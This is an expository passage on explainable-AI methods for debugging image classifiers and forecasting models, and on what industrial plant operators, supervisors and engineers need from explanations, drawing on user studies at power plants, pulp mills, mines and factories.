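The engineer sees each branch with pictures of the feature behind it, including the photographs in which the feature is strongest, heatmaps showing where it appears, and altered photographs that exaggerate it.

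A standard image classifier misclassified 30.9% of photographs of purses. The error rate rose to 41.8% when one feature, which looked like a buckle in the pictures, was weak, and those photographs accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses. When the classifier labelled a dog as a Rhodesian ridgeback, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall but 31.8% of the time when a feature resembling a dog collar was weak.

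Barlow ranks branches by multiplying each branch's error rate by its share of all errors. The cold starts score 0.60 × 0.24, or about 0.14. The ordinary cases score only 0.039 × 0.76, or about 0.03, even though they contain three times as many errors. The ranking favours groups in which errors are both concentrated and numerous, which seems a sensible way to direct an engineer's time.

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft tried Barlow for an hour each. All of them could describe the features in at least one of the two classes they examined, and ten could do so in both. One noticed a feature for hair in the seat-belt class and said the model should not use it. These results are encouraging but somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the first class from a set with easily described features. Nobody did the same task without Barlow for comparison. Barlow also finds correlations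 rather than causes. For example, purses without buckles might be hard to recognise because they are small or because people photograph them differently, rather than because the buckle is missing.

### Clustering the attributions

Slice discovery and Barlow both start from errors, so they can miss a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) names this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In machine learning, the cause is usually a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

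Two image classifiers were both good at recognising horses in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. But for some images, one classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text, and nobody had noticed.

Reading heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large data set, so the team developed spectral relevance analysis to cluster them. It first computes a heatmap for every image in a class. To do this, it works back through the network from the model's output, dividing each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. The heatmap's pixel values then add up to the output. The analysis shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones. It also measures how clearly the groups separate, to show the engineer which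 classes deserve attention.

For horses, the engineer sees four groups. The important region is the horse and rider in one group, the hurdles and other equipment in another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. The other classifier, a neural network, had a different fault. One group of its aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the border, mostly plain blue for aeroplanes, that was added to make each picture square. The researchers had missed this when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

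The researchers confirmed the faults by changing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's horse prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Changing the border strongly affected the aeroplane predictions. These tests are better evidence than a heatmap alone because they show what the model does when the suspected cue is added or removed.

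The method can only find artefacts that are in the data, and it probably works best when the artefact stays in roughly the same place. Someone still has to decide which groups are faults, such as whether the model should use hurdles, which often appear with horses. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how well separated the groups are, which helps an engineer with hundreds of classes decide where to look first.

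A factory could cluster its alarm attributions in the same way. If all the alarms in one cluster came from one machine and were attributed almost entirely to temperature, a technician could inspect that machine's temperature sensor.

### Searching beyond the test set

A test set may contain few or no examples of a rare failure, so *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) searches for new inputs that produce a chosen behaviour, such as a confident error. The engineer describes plausible inputs with a program that turns a list of settings z into an image g(z). For simple scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, the settings are the objects' shapes, colours and positions. For handwritten digits, the program is a neural network trained to generate them.

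The engineer also chooses a target, for example that the model should be 100% confident that an image contains a cube. Few images hit a target exactly, so the search accepts near misses and looks for settings with a high value of

p(z) × exp(−(f(g(z)) − target)² / 2σ²)

where p(z) is how plausible the settings are, f is the model's confidence, and σ controls how near a miss must be. With σ at 0.05, as in the experiments, an image with 95% confidence keeps 61% of its plausibility score, while one with 80% confidence keeps about 0.03%. The factor p(z) keeps the search among realistic images. Without it, the search would mostly return strange pictures that no camera would ever take.

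The researchers find confident errors by generating scenes without the target object. If no scene contains a sphere, any confident detection of a sphere is an error, so nobody has to label the scenes. In one scene with only cylinders and cubes, the model was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. A heatmap highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers removed the cylinder, the model's confidence fell to 0.1%.

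The comparison with ordinary testing is the most useful part of the study. The 15,000 test scenes contained no confident errors of the "two cylinders" kind, but the search produced some. Another test set, of 10,000 handwritten digits, contained 84 apparent confident errors, but when the researchers checked them by hand, 60 were wrong labels rather than wrong predictions. An engineer who worked only from that test set would have spent most of the time studying mistakes the model hadn't made, although correcting those labels would still be worthwhile.

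The search also produced a different ranking of two digit classifiers. On the test data, the first had 71% accuracy and the second 61%. On images that the search had selected for high confidence, the first was right 72% of the time and the second 80%. This comparison uses ten hand-labelled images per digit for each model, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it suggests that the classifier with the higher test accuracy was overconfident.

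In the alarm example, an engineer could build a generator from readings taken shortly before breakdowns and search its output for readings that the model rates as low risk. Each result would be a possible silent breakdown. Because breakdowns are rare, the generator would have little to learn from and might produce readings that no machine could give. Booth and colleagues mention similar limits and warn that finding no bad examples does not show that a model is free from defects.

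### Engineers and planted faults

These methods can draw an engineer's attention to a fault, but the engineer still has to recognise it. Researchers test whether people do by planting faults, so that they know the right answer. Most of these tests date from 2020 to 2022 and used small image classifiers or tables of data. They are evidence about the tools and models of that period, but provide little evidence about how developers of today's large language models investigate failures.

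In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a readable model that adds up one curve per feature, and five used SHAP on a more complex model. The researchers had built in common problems. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless engineer might when filling in missing values.

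| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to guide improvements | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| The same information included twice | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 of 11 |
| One category split under several names | 1 of 11 |

The scoring was generous because any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. The problem that most people noticed also needed no explanation tool, since participants were asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. The explanations clearly showed the false ages as a spike at 38, yet one participant concluded that the spike "makes sense". Participants rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

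A survey of 197 data scientists used the same model and tools. For about half of them, the researchers swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these nonsensical explanations had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable rating. People who saw the readable model answered questions about the displays more accurately than those who saw SHAP.

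Everyone in both studies used an explanation tool, so the results can't show whether the tools helped or harmed. They do show that people can fail to recognise a visible fault, as most of the experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study did.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested explanations separately from the people using them. They trained a model on images in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo. The model could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the background. The attributions correctly showed this. They were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, the attributions for those images looked very similar to those from a model trained with the right labels. Several methods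 also produced nearly the same picture after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers, rating whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With the third method, both medians were 3. Some people still recommended the model that relied on the background. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, so the attributions added little.

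Finding a corner case is harder when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one test, they added a hospital's tag to X-rays of the youngest children, so that a model could estimate age from the tag instead of the bones. Attributions highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it for a sound model that ignored the tag, which would lead an engineer to look for a fault that didn't exist. Reliance on a blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers tested for it.

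They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 3 |
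| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the faulty model. This is fair, but the ratings contain a weak signal that might at least make an engineer hesitate. Attributions and concepts lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, while the sound model's median stayed at 4. Concepts worked best after a warning, which makes sense because someone has to name a concept before the method can measure it.

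*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a score for how well any type of explanation can reveal an unknown spurious correlation, and argues that some types may be effective. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain information about a fault that a program can measure but a person overlooks.

The choice of images also matters. To represent an unknown fault, the X-ray experiments compared explanations for images without the tag, so the explanations couldn't highlight it. Attribution clustering covers the whole data set and groups the tagged images together. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag is much more likely to notice it by looking at a group of fifty heatmaps than at a few untagged images.

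A study with a richer set of tools had better results. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) built an experimental interface and gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour to examine a model that recognised ten species of bird. The practitioners could move between a table of errors, heatmaps, written lists of the features the model used, and a search page. The model's faults came from the choice of training pictures. For example, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and the pine grosbeaks were mostly red males, so the model confused the yellow females with another species.

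Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs successfully. The average was 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and the most successful found seven. They often used written summaries to find frequent problems and heatmaps to investigate rare ones. Some who had little experience with images didn't know where to start. Three very experienced participants found fewer than two bugs because they did not want to debug by looking at features.

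Participants mostly investigated the model's errors. They seldom thought to check classes with high accuracy, so they tended to miss cases where the model was right for the wrong reason unless the researchers prompted them. Some assumed that any feature highlighted in a correct prediction was a good one. Others formed a theory from a few images and didn't test it. One decided that the model was biased towards colour, found images that supported this, and stopped looking for other bugs.

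This study also had no group without explanations, and the nudges make the average hard to interpret. Balayn's participants set out to find faults, whereas those in the dog-breed studies gave a verdict on a model. They could also compare many images and count how often a feature appeared with an error. In earlier interviews, where practitioners had fewer explanations, most had skipped checking their theories. The ability to compare and check probably helped at least as much as any single type of explanation, though the study didn't separate the two.

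### From diagnosis to repair

Finding a fault makes a model more robust only if somebody repairs it and the repair works. The studies above proposed many repairs but did not check whether they worked.

| Study | Possible repair | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Collect more cases from the slice, or delay use in those conditions | Whether the model really did worse on the slice |
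| Singla and colleagues | Add dogs without collars; hide the buckles during training | Whether practitioners understood the failure and could suggest a remedy |
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | Clean the source tags from the data; vary the borders | Whether editing an image changed the prediction |
| Booth and colleagues | Train on the generated failures; correct wrong labels | Whether the search produced the intended behaviour |
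| Balayn and colleagues | Treat male and female birds as separate classes; use sharper images | Whether the suggested correction was relevant |

None of these checks tested a repaired model on new data. They are evidence that explanations can help engineers form good theories about failures, but not yet that models repaired using those theories are more robust.

Another repair is to change the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. As Adebayo and colleagues note in their 2020 paper, earlier researchers had corrected models by penalising unwanted attributions during training. A simple version is

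loss = prediction error + λ × (attribution to the source tag)²

where a larger λ makes reliance on the tag more costly. The engineer has to know about the tag first. The penalty also acts on the attribution rather than directly on the model's behaviour. If the attribution method is one that barely responds to changes in the upper layers, the training could produce a clean heatmap while the model went on using the tag. The engineer should therefore repeat the Ferrari test after training, by pasting the tag onto other pictures.

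*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) connects explanation directly to repair. It concerns models that first score concepts people can recognise, such as a type of beak or a stretch of water, and then make a prediction from those scores. A user marks the concepts that the model shouldn't rely on, and the method removes them and retrains the model. Users can therefore act directly on a fault they notice, because the concepts that explain a prediction are also the ones they mark to change the model. The researchers ran six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts on two image data sets, each with two types of model. But six sessions with volunteers on standard data sets can't show how well the method would work for engineers in a plant, where the suspicious concept might be a slow drift in a sensor. Adebayo and colleagues likewise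 caution that their findings on images may not carry over to time series, the form most factory data takes.

Restricting the operating range requires no retraining. The factory could switch off the model for the first half hour after a cold start and have a person inspect the machine. If that person is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 95.0% to 96.0%. This works only if the system can recognise a cold start. Software can check whether the machine has been running for less than thirty minutes, but "the readings look a bit unusual" is too vague to check.

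After any repair, the engineer has to measure accuracy again on fresh cases, both in the slice and outside it. Suppose that retraining raises accuracy on cold starts from 40% to 80% but lowers it from 96.1% to 95.5% elsewhere. The average rises only from 95.0% to 95.2%. Among 10,000 cases, there are 80 fewer errors on cold starts and about 59 more on ordinary cases, and whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The engineer also needs enough fresh cases. With 200 new cold starts, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but with ten the margin is about 25 points, too wide to show that the repair worked.

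Removing a spurious cue can even lower average accuracy. Singla and colleagues give the example of plates, which a model may recognise partly by the food on them. If the test photographs also show food on the plates, a model that ignores the food will probably score worse, although it would do better on an empty plate. An engineer judged only on average accuracy would have a reason to leave the model relying on the cue.

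## What do operators and supervisors need when a prediction arrives?

An operator has to deal with a prediction while running the plant, whereas a data scientist can spend weeks tracing a fault in a model. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) compares the people who use AI in plants that turn raw materials into products such as pulp, metal and chemicals. Process engineers have a strong grounding in theory, and they mostly deal with slow losses of quality or efficiency, so they have time to investigate. Operators often have to respond quickly to keep the plant safe, and their knowledge depends heavily on their experience of that particular plant.

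Plant operators may follow readings from several hundred sensors on several displays. Automation handles most tasks while production is steady but gives little help during start-ups, shutdowns and disturbances, so operators have the least support when they are busiest. Kotriwala and colleagues conclude that operators mainly need local explanations. They also think designers should consider how long a person takes to understand an explanation, but they knew of only one publication that had measured this. They present these conclusions as theses that still need testing.

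*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann et al., 2024) describes the work at Boxberg, a large coal-fired power station in Germany. Four or five operators watch a 900-megawatt unit in shifts of 8 to 12 hours, and they call a shift good when almost nothing happens. When something goes wrong, they have to search dozens or even hundreds of signals for the cause, which may not be on any screen. One operator pointed out that you have to stand next to an engine to hear that it is running strangely. Control-room operators therefore send field operators to inspect and fix the equipment.

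In a pulp mill, the main difficulty is the delay between an adjustment and its effect. *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes work with operators who cook wood chips in chemicals to remove lignin, the substance that holds the fibres together. The operators try to control the Kappa number, which measures how much lignin remains in the pulp, but an adjustment usually takes several hours to affect it. By then the wood may have changed or somebody may have made another adjustment, so even an experienced operator can't easily tell what worked, and one said that they currently guess a lot.

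### Three prototypes

The EXPLAIN project, which ran from May 2022 to April 2025, designed AI tools for this kind of work. Its researchers visited plants, studied how operators made decisions, and tested prototypes with them over three rounds of design. The project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* reports what users said about a forecasting tool for a copper mine, an anomaly detector for Boxberg, and an inspection tool for circuit boards.

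| | Copper mine | Power plant | Circuit boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | A forecast of the process | A warning that readings are abnormal | A possible defect in a photograph |
| Explanations shown | Similar past period; sensor plots; uncertainty band; choice of models | Similar past anomalies; each sensor's contribution; actual and normal signal; related alarms; short text | Heatmap; picture of a sound component |
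| What users found helpful | Overview of the sensors; past strategies that worked | Location of the fault; comparison with the normal signal; logbook entries | Heatmap and comparison together |
| What caused difficulty | Old trends drawn over current ones; meaning of the uncertainty band | Screens already full; sensor codes | Too little interaction for someone who inspects many images |

The guidebook doesn't report how many people took part for the mine or the circuit boards, so "users" could be a few people or many. Separate publications give the numbers for the power plant and for an evaluation of forecasts in the mine.

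### Forecasts in a mine and a pulp mill

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting dashboard with eight control-room operators from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. The dashboard forecast the Kappa of the mill's pulp, or how much copper the mine would recover through flotation, a process in which chemicals make copper minerals stick to air bubbles that carry them to the surface. It also showed a grid of feature weights, a panel on the accuracy of past forecasts, and plots of individual sensors. The operators tried it in a separate room because a test in the control room might have interfered with production. The researchers recorded interviews with them and sorted the answers by theme.

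The system only makes forecasts, but most participants thought it would adjust the important features itself to improve the results. A few thought it could directly change the chemicals in the mine or the cooking conditions in the mill. This mistake is easy to make in a plant where automatic controls already open valves and calculate doses. An operator who makes it might wait for the model to correct a problem, or might not report a bad forecast for fear of disturbing the process. These operators needed to understand what the system does before they could use any reason for a forecast.

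To make sense of a forecast, operators and supervisors compared sensors and looked for a pattern they recognised, as they normally do when the process drifts. Their control systems let them plot several variables on one chart, but in the prototype they had to find a sensor, remember its value and scroll to the next one. One operator said they would trust the system more if it let them compare variables as they do now.

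Hashmati and colleagues heard something similar at the pulp mill. They interviewed five operators for 30 to 40 minutes each, held design workshops with six, and had three try the resulting prototype from their control room for about 45 minutes each. Twelve people took part, some twice. The workshop participants considered an overview of the sensors essential because it showed what the model was taking into account. The interviewees wanted brief, direct exchanges with the system. One compared such an exchange to two colleagues trying to agree on what to do next when neither can be sure whose idea is better.

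These results fit the guidebook's finding that operators in the mine got more from the sensor overview than from the list of models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated groups, since the two published studies share a researcher and both involved pulp mills. But in both cases operators wanted access to the process data as much as an explanation of the model.

The final design at the pulp mill predicted Kappa 90 minutes ahead. Adjustments take hours to have their full effect, so the prediction mostly reflects earlier decisions. An operator can use it to see that Kappa is drifting, but probably can't tell from it whether a correction made now will be enough.

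Past cases can help with the longer delay, because the operator can see what someone did in a similar situation and how it turned out hours later. Users at the mine liked the idea but were confused when the prototype drew old trends over current ones. An operator could easily mistake last month's copper recovery for today's.

### An anomaly in a power plant

The Boxberg prototype instead alerts the operator that something is abnormal, and the operator has to decide whether the alert is correct, where the problem is and what to do about it.

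The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a set of readings and then rebuild them. Dix and colleagues trained it on periods when the plant was running normally. It rebuilds normal readings well, but it pulls abnormal ones back towards what it learned, leaving a gap between the actual signal and the rebuilt one. A large total gap counts as an anomaly. The dashboard then calculates each sensor's contribution, which in a simple version is

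share of sensor i = eᵢ / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

where eᵢ is the gap for sensor i, added up over the period of the anomaly. Suppose that in a mill that grinds coal the gaps are 6 for the motor current, 3 for the air flow and 1 for the outlet temperature. The shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the operator sees them in a ring chart.

The same calculation provides two other explanations. The rebuilt signal estimates how the sensor should have behaved, and the dashboard can draw it next to the actual signal. The gaps can also be compared with those from past anomalies. If an anomaly two weeks ago had shares of 58%, 32% and 10%, a clustering program would probably group it with today's. Field operators keep a logbook of repairs, and if the entry for that day records a clogged mill, the operator has a possible cause and a known remedy. Different faults can disturb the same sensors, though, so the operator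 still has to check for a clog.

In September 2023 the team showed the dashboard to operators who were training at a simulator centre, and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. They included control-room and field operators with a few months to 40 years of experience. Each rated the parts of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

All five operators gave the ring chart of sensor contributions the highest rating, saying it would help them decide where to send the field operator. Most also gave the highest rating to the comparison with a normal signal. To make that comparison today, they have to look up a sensor's limits in one part of the control system and check them against the readings in another. They also liked the list of related alarms. The researchers had doubted its value because the control system already displays every alarm, but the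 operators said they lose time searching for the relevant ones.

Operators could imagine keeping the dashboard on a separate screen or opening it when an alert arrived, since their existing screens were quite full. One suggested an adjustable alert threshold so that nobody would have to keep watching the dashboard. Field operators did not ask for a mobile app. They discuss the problem with colleagues at the control-room screens before they go out, so two people with different knowledge often use the same explanation. An experienced control-room operator can read the plant's sensor codes, but a new field operator may not know which equipment a code refers to. After the interviews, the team added a decoder for the codes and a short plain-language summary, but reports no ratings for either.

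All five also agreed that the system should only raise the alarm and leave the decision to them. They worried mainly about the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly.

After a demonstration, five people rated what they expected to find helpful. Nobody used the dashboard to diagnose a fault, and it ran on exported data rather than in the live plant. The participants' reasons are more convincing than their scores, because they cited particular searches and comparisons that operators now do by hand.

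### A rejected circuit board

An inspection operator at the end of a production line decides whether each product passes. For smaller and simpler products, a model can flag possible defects in a photograph, but the operator makes the final decision. According to the EXPLAIN Project, these operators need to know which inspection criterion the product failed, which part is responsible and where that part appears in the photograph. They also need some background on the model, such as who labelled its training photographs and when it was last updated.

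The prototype combined a heatmap with a picture of a good component, and users appreciated having both. A heatmap can direct the operator to a particular solder joint but can't show whether it has too much solder or too little. The operator can see that by comparing the joint with the good one in the picture. This comparison is also easier to read than the mine's overlapping trends, because the operator looks at two separate pictures of the same object.

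Some of the users' other comments sound more like a data scientist's. They found it helpful to see a plot in which unusual images stood apart from the training data, and they proposed adding images with wrong or unclear explanations to the next training set. The guidebook does not give these users' jobs. The design of the inspection tool may partly explain the overlap. ITEA, the European research programme behind the project, reports that one partner now uses the tool internally and that people without machine-learning expertise can configure it. Someone who sets up an inspection has to think about training images, even if they spend most of their time checking boards.

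### Causes and correlations

Feature attributions were the favourite explanation at Boxberg but caused problems in the mine and the pulp mill. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants did not understand the grid of feature weights at first glance, though it helped them decide which sensors to look at first. Participants who knew little about AI often assumed that an important feature would cause the forecast value to change. This matches how operators think about a plant, where more heat or a different dose of chemicals has a known effect later in the process.

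A forecasting model has no such commitment to causes. It uses whatever predicts the answer, and the pulp-mill operators were puzzled to find that Kappa was an important feature for forecasting Kappa. Suppose that Kappa is normally 30 and a model forecasts the next hour as

forecast = 0.9 × current Kappa + 0.1 × 30

If Kappa is now 34, the forecast is 33.6. That is 3.6 above a normal forecast of 30, and the attribution assigns the whole difference to the current Kappa. The explanation is faithful and the forecast may be excellent, but the operator learns only that Kappa will stay high because it is high now, not what raised it or what would bring it down. In the mine, the model also used the day of the month, which operators don't work with and couldn't see the point of.

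In the factory alarm example, misreading the attribution could lead to the wrong action. With both readings high, the predicted risk was 0.75, with 0.375 attributed to vibration and 0.275 to temperature. Heat may make a shaking bearing wear faster, in which case cooling the machine protects the bearing. Or a worn bearing may cause both the shaking and the heat. Cooling would then lower the temperature reading and reduce the predicted risk to 0.40, which would silence the alarm but leave the bearing just as worn. The same formula could fit the data in both cases, so the attribution would be identical. A mechanic who has replaced a few of these bearings may well know which explanation is right, but the model contains no information about it.

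Lambert (2025), in slides for the German Aerospace Center, distinguishes root-cause analysis from explanations of an anomaly detector's output. Root-cause analysis looks for the underlying cause of an anomaly, which may have occurred before the period the detector flagged. An explanation of the detector identifies the variables that influenced its output during that period, without accounting for how they affect one another. If a blocked pipe upstream makes a tank overheat an hour later, the explanation may point only to the tank.

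Attributions could still be useful at Boxberg because the operators wanted a place to start looking. A field operator who follows the chart to the overheated tank can inspect it, find nothing wrong and follow the pipe back, losing a few minutes. A pulp-mill operator who treats an important feature as a control may change the cooking conditions and not discover the mistake for hours. Attributions are safer when someone can check them against the equipment before acting.

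Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators could better judge a forecast if its explanation used the variables operators consider essential, even when the model uses different ones. This could make the display easier to follow, but it makes the explanation less faithful to the model. If the model relies on the day of the month and the screen shows only temperature and chemical dose, the operator will trust the forecast for a false reason. It seems better to train the model on variables that operators recognise, or to plot those variables separately and label them as process data. The mine's dashboard in the EXPLAIN guidebook is closer to the second option, since its listed explanations include sensor plots and past cases but no grid of feature weights.

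### Words, pictures and confidence

Findings differ on whether operators prefer explanations as text or charts. At REHAU, a plastics manufacturer, two former operators told Heider and colleagues that people at the machines want two or three sentences of text rather than graphs, dashboards or mathematical formulas. The Boxberg operators rated charts highly, and a written summary came up in the discussions as an addition to the charts.

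*Explainability Requirements for Time Series Forecasts* (2024) found nearly the opposite of the REHAU preference. Researchers showed 23 participants at a mid-sized German energy company five types of explanation and tested whether each helped them understand a forecast. Visual explanations, including decision trees and feature importance charts, improved the domain experts' understanding, while text tended to confuse them.

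The difference may come partly from what each explanation had to convey. REHAU's assistant was to recommend machine settings, and "lower the pressure because this material is softer" fits easily into a sentence, while the shape of a forecast over the next day is hard to put into words. The participants also differed, since the energy company's experts work with forecasts and may read charts more often than someone on a production line. The energy result has the advantage of coming from a direct test of participants' understanding, whereas the REHAU preference is a second-hand report. However, feature importance can help someone understand a forecast without showing them what to change in the plant.

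A prediction's confidence is hard to display clearly. The EXPLAIN Project considers uncertainty important for operators, because no model captures every disturbance in a plant, but some users of the mine's prototype understood the uncertainty band better than others. In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, some participants mistook the ranges in the accuracy panel for limits within which copper recovery or Kappa should stay. Suppose the forecast for Kappa is 30 and half of past forecasts were within 2 points of the true value, so the panel shows 28 to 32. If the mill's target is 29 to 31, an operator who mistakes this range for the target will think a Kappa of 31.8 is fine. Even after the researchers explained the ranges, participants generally did not use them to judge the forecast.

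Facility managers, who look after buildings, did ask for confidence levels. In *How to Explain It to Facility Managers?*, Degen, Budnik and colleagues (2021) interviewed four of them about a system that reports incidents such as a faulty air conditioner. The researchers compared what the managers expected from fixed rules, which give a certain answer, and from machine learning, which doesn't. For machine learning, all four wanted several possible explanations of the incident, a confidence level for each, and details in the language of building technology. They could then compare the options with their own experience. A confidence level for each possible fault is probably easier to use than a band around a curve, because it helps the manager decide what to check first.

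Needs can also change during a single job. Energy engineers, who maintain a building's services while trying to keep costs down, needed different explanations at different steps of their work. When the factory alarm sounds, the operator might want to know where to look. Once the mechanic arrives, the operator might want to know what a similar fault turned out to be, and before restarting the machine, whether the readings are back to normal.

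Several of these preferences suggest that operators should be able to ask for an explanation instead of getting one every time. The Boxberg operators gave crowded screens as the reason. A manager at REHAU also thought explanations should appear on request, not with every prediction or change of settings. The alert still has to appear automatically and include enough information for the operator to decide whether to ask for more.

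### Supervisors

Heider and colleagues describe supervisors in the most detail. They held a pilot interview with REHAU's director of smart factories and some of his staff, then four main interviews of about 45 minutes each. The interviewees described what people in each role would want from the planned assistant.

| Role | Preferred form | Information wanted | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Two or three sentences, perhaps with pictures of possible faults | The main reasons for a suggested setting | On request |
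| Team leader | Text and graphs | More detail on the process and on how the model was trained | When production is not going to plan |
| Production manager | High-level graphs and dashboards | Performance over time; causes of errors; who was responsible for the model's development | Mainly when performance is poor |

Interviewees thought team leaders needed more in-depth explanations than operators, perhaps because operators don't call them about the easy cases. One interviewee added that team leaders might not care about explanations at all while production was on schedule. Team leaders would get fewer calls for help if the assistant gave good advice, and more if its advice was bad or confusing.

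For the factory alarm, an operator might read: "Vibration and temperature are both high. Neither alone would have set off the alarm. The same pattern came before the worn bearing in March." The team leader might also want a graph of both readings since the start of the shift, to see which rose first and whether nearby machines show the same pattern.

A production manager is more likely to review a quarter's alarms together than to study one. Suppose there were 40 alarms in a quarter, mechanics found a real fault after 30 of them, and another 6 machines broke down without warning. The alarms were right 75% of the time and caught 30 of the 36 faults, or 83%. If five of the six missed breakdowns happened on a new type of machine, the machine type is probably the reason, and the manager can ask for more data before buying another. Heider and colleagues suggest that the assistant could explain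 its own weak areas, for example by reporting that it had few examples or that the readings were noisy.

Like data scientists, production managers have to consider the silent breakdowns and need to know how the model behaves as a whole. But managers need much less detail and have different decisions to make, such as whether to keep using the assistant or pay for better sensors.

In the EXPLAIN guidebook's slightly different division, decision-makers may need high-level insights and technical operators may need detailed justifications. This fits REHAU's production managers but not its team leaders, whom the interviewees expected to want more detail than operators. How much detail a supervisor needs probably depends on how close they are to the machine when the problem occurs, rather than on seniority.

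Team leaders also have a reason to want everyone to see the same explanation. One interviewee at REHAU thought that personalised explanations might suit individual operators but would make the job much harder for the team leaders and process engineers who come to help. Someone called to a stopped machine at night would first have to learn to read an unfamiliar display.

There is little direct evidence on shift leaders and managers. None of Heider and colleagues' four main interviewees was working as a team leader or production manager. One was a process engineer who supervised operators and had once been a team leader, and another had started as an operator and risen into plant management. The claims about production managers come from that second person and a member of the data department. Operators and team leaders at one of the two plants were expected to want explanations more often than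 those at the other, where a single operator sometimes runs several lines. Heider and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how people work with the machines, but each plant's view came largely from one person.

EXPLAIN adds little about supervisors. The five roles in its guidebook are a power-plant dispatcher, a control-room operator, a power-plant operator, a vibration analyst and an inspection operator. The published evaluations at Boxberg, in the mine and in the pulp mills involved only operators. The four facility managers in Degen and colleagues' study choose a response to an incident and start it, so they have something in common with both operators and shift leaders, but managing a building is quite different from supervising a crew.

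In a project on forecasting home energy use, Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2024, *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*) report that operational managers would accept somewhat lower accuracy in return for a clearer explanation, and that they preferred visual explanations and simple mathematics. The answers came from the energy specialists the researchers interviewed and five other energy experts. The researchers designed the questionnaire on the assumption that operational managers want to know in depth how each feature affects a prediction, so it is weak evidence that managers need that much detail.

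## When does what-if exploration help, and when does it mislead?

Someone who receives an unwelcome prediction often wants to know what would change it. They can try different inputs themselves, which is what-if exploration, or have a program search for a counterfactual. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) describes a method that combines the two by letting users adjust the conditions in a counterfactual and then ask follow-up "What if?" questions.

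What-if exploration depends on the user asking a good question. Forty sensors give 780 pairs of readings to change together, and an operator with an alarm sounding will try very few of them. An automated search can cover many more combinations, but somebody has to define what counts as a small change.

### How the search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a widely used form of the search. They were thinking of people affected by automated decisions, such as a person refused a loan, who might want to understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time. For a model f, an original input x and a wanted output y′, the search looks for the new input x′ that minimises

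λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The term in brackets is the gap between the new prediction and the target, and d is the distance between the new input and the original. The number λ controls how much the gap counts. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target.

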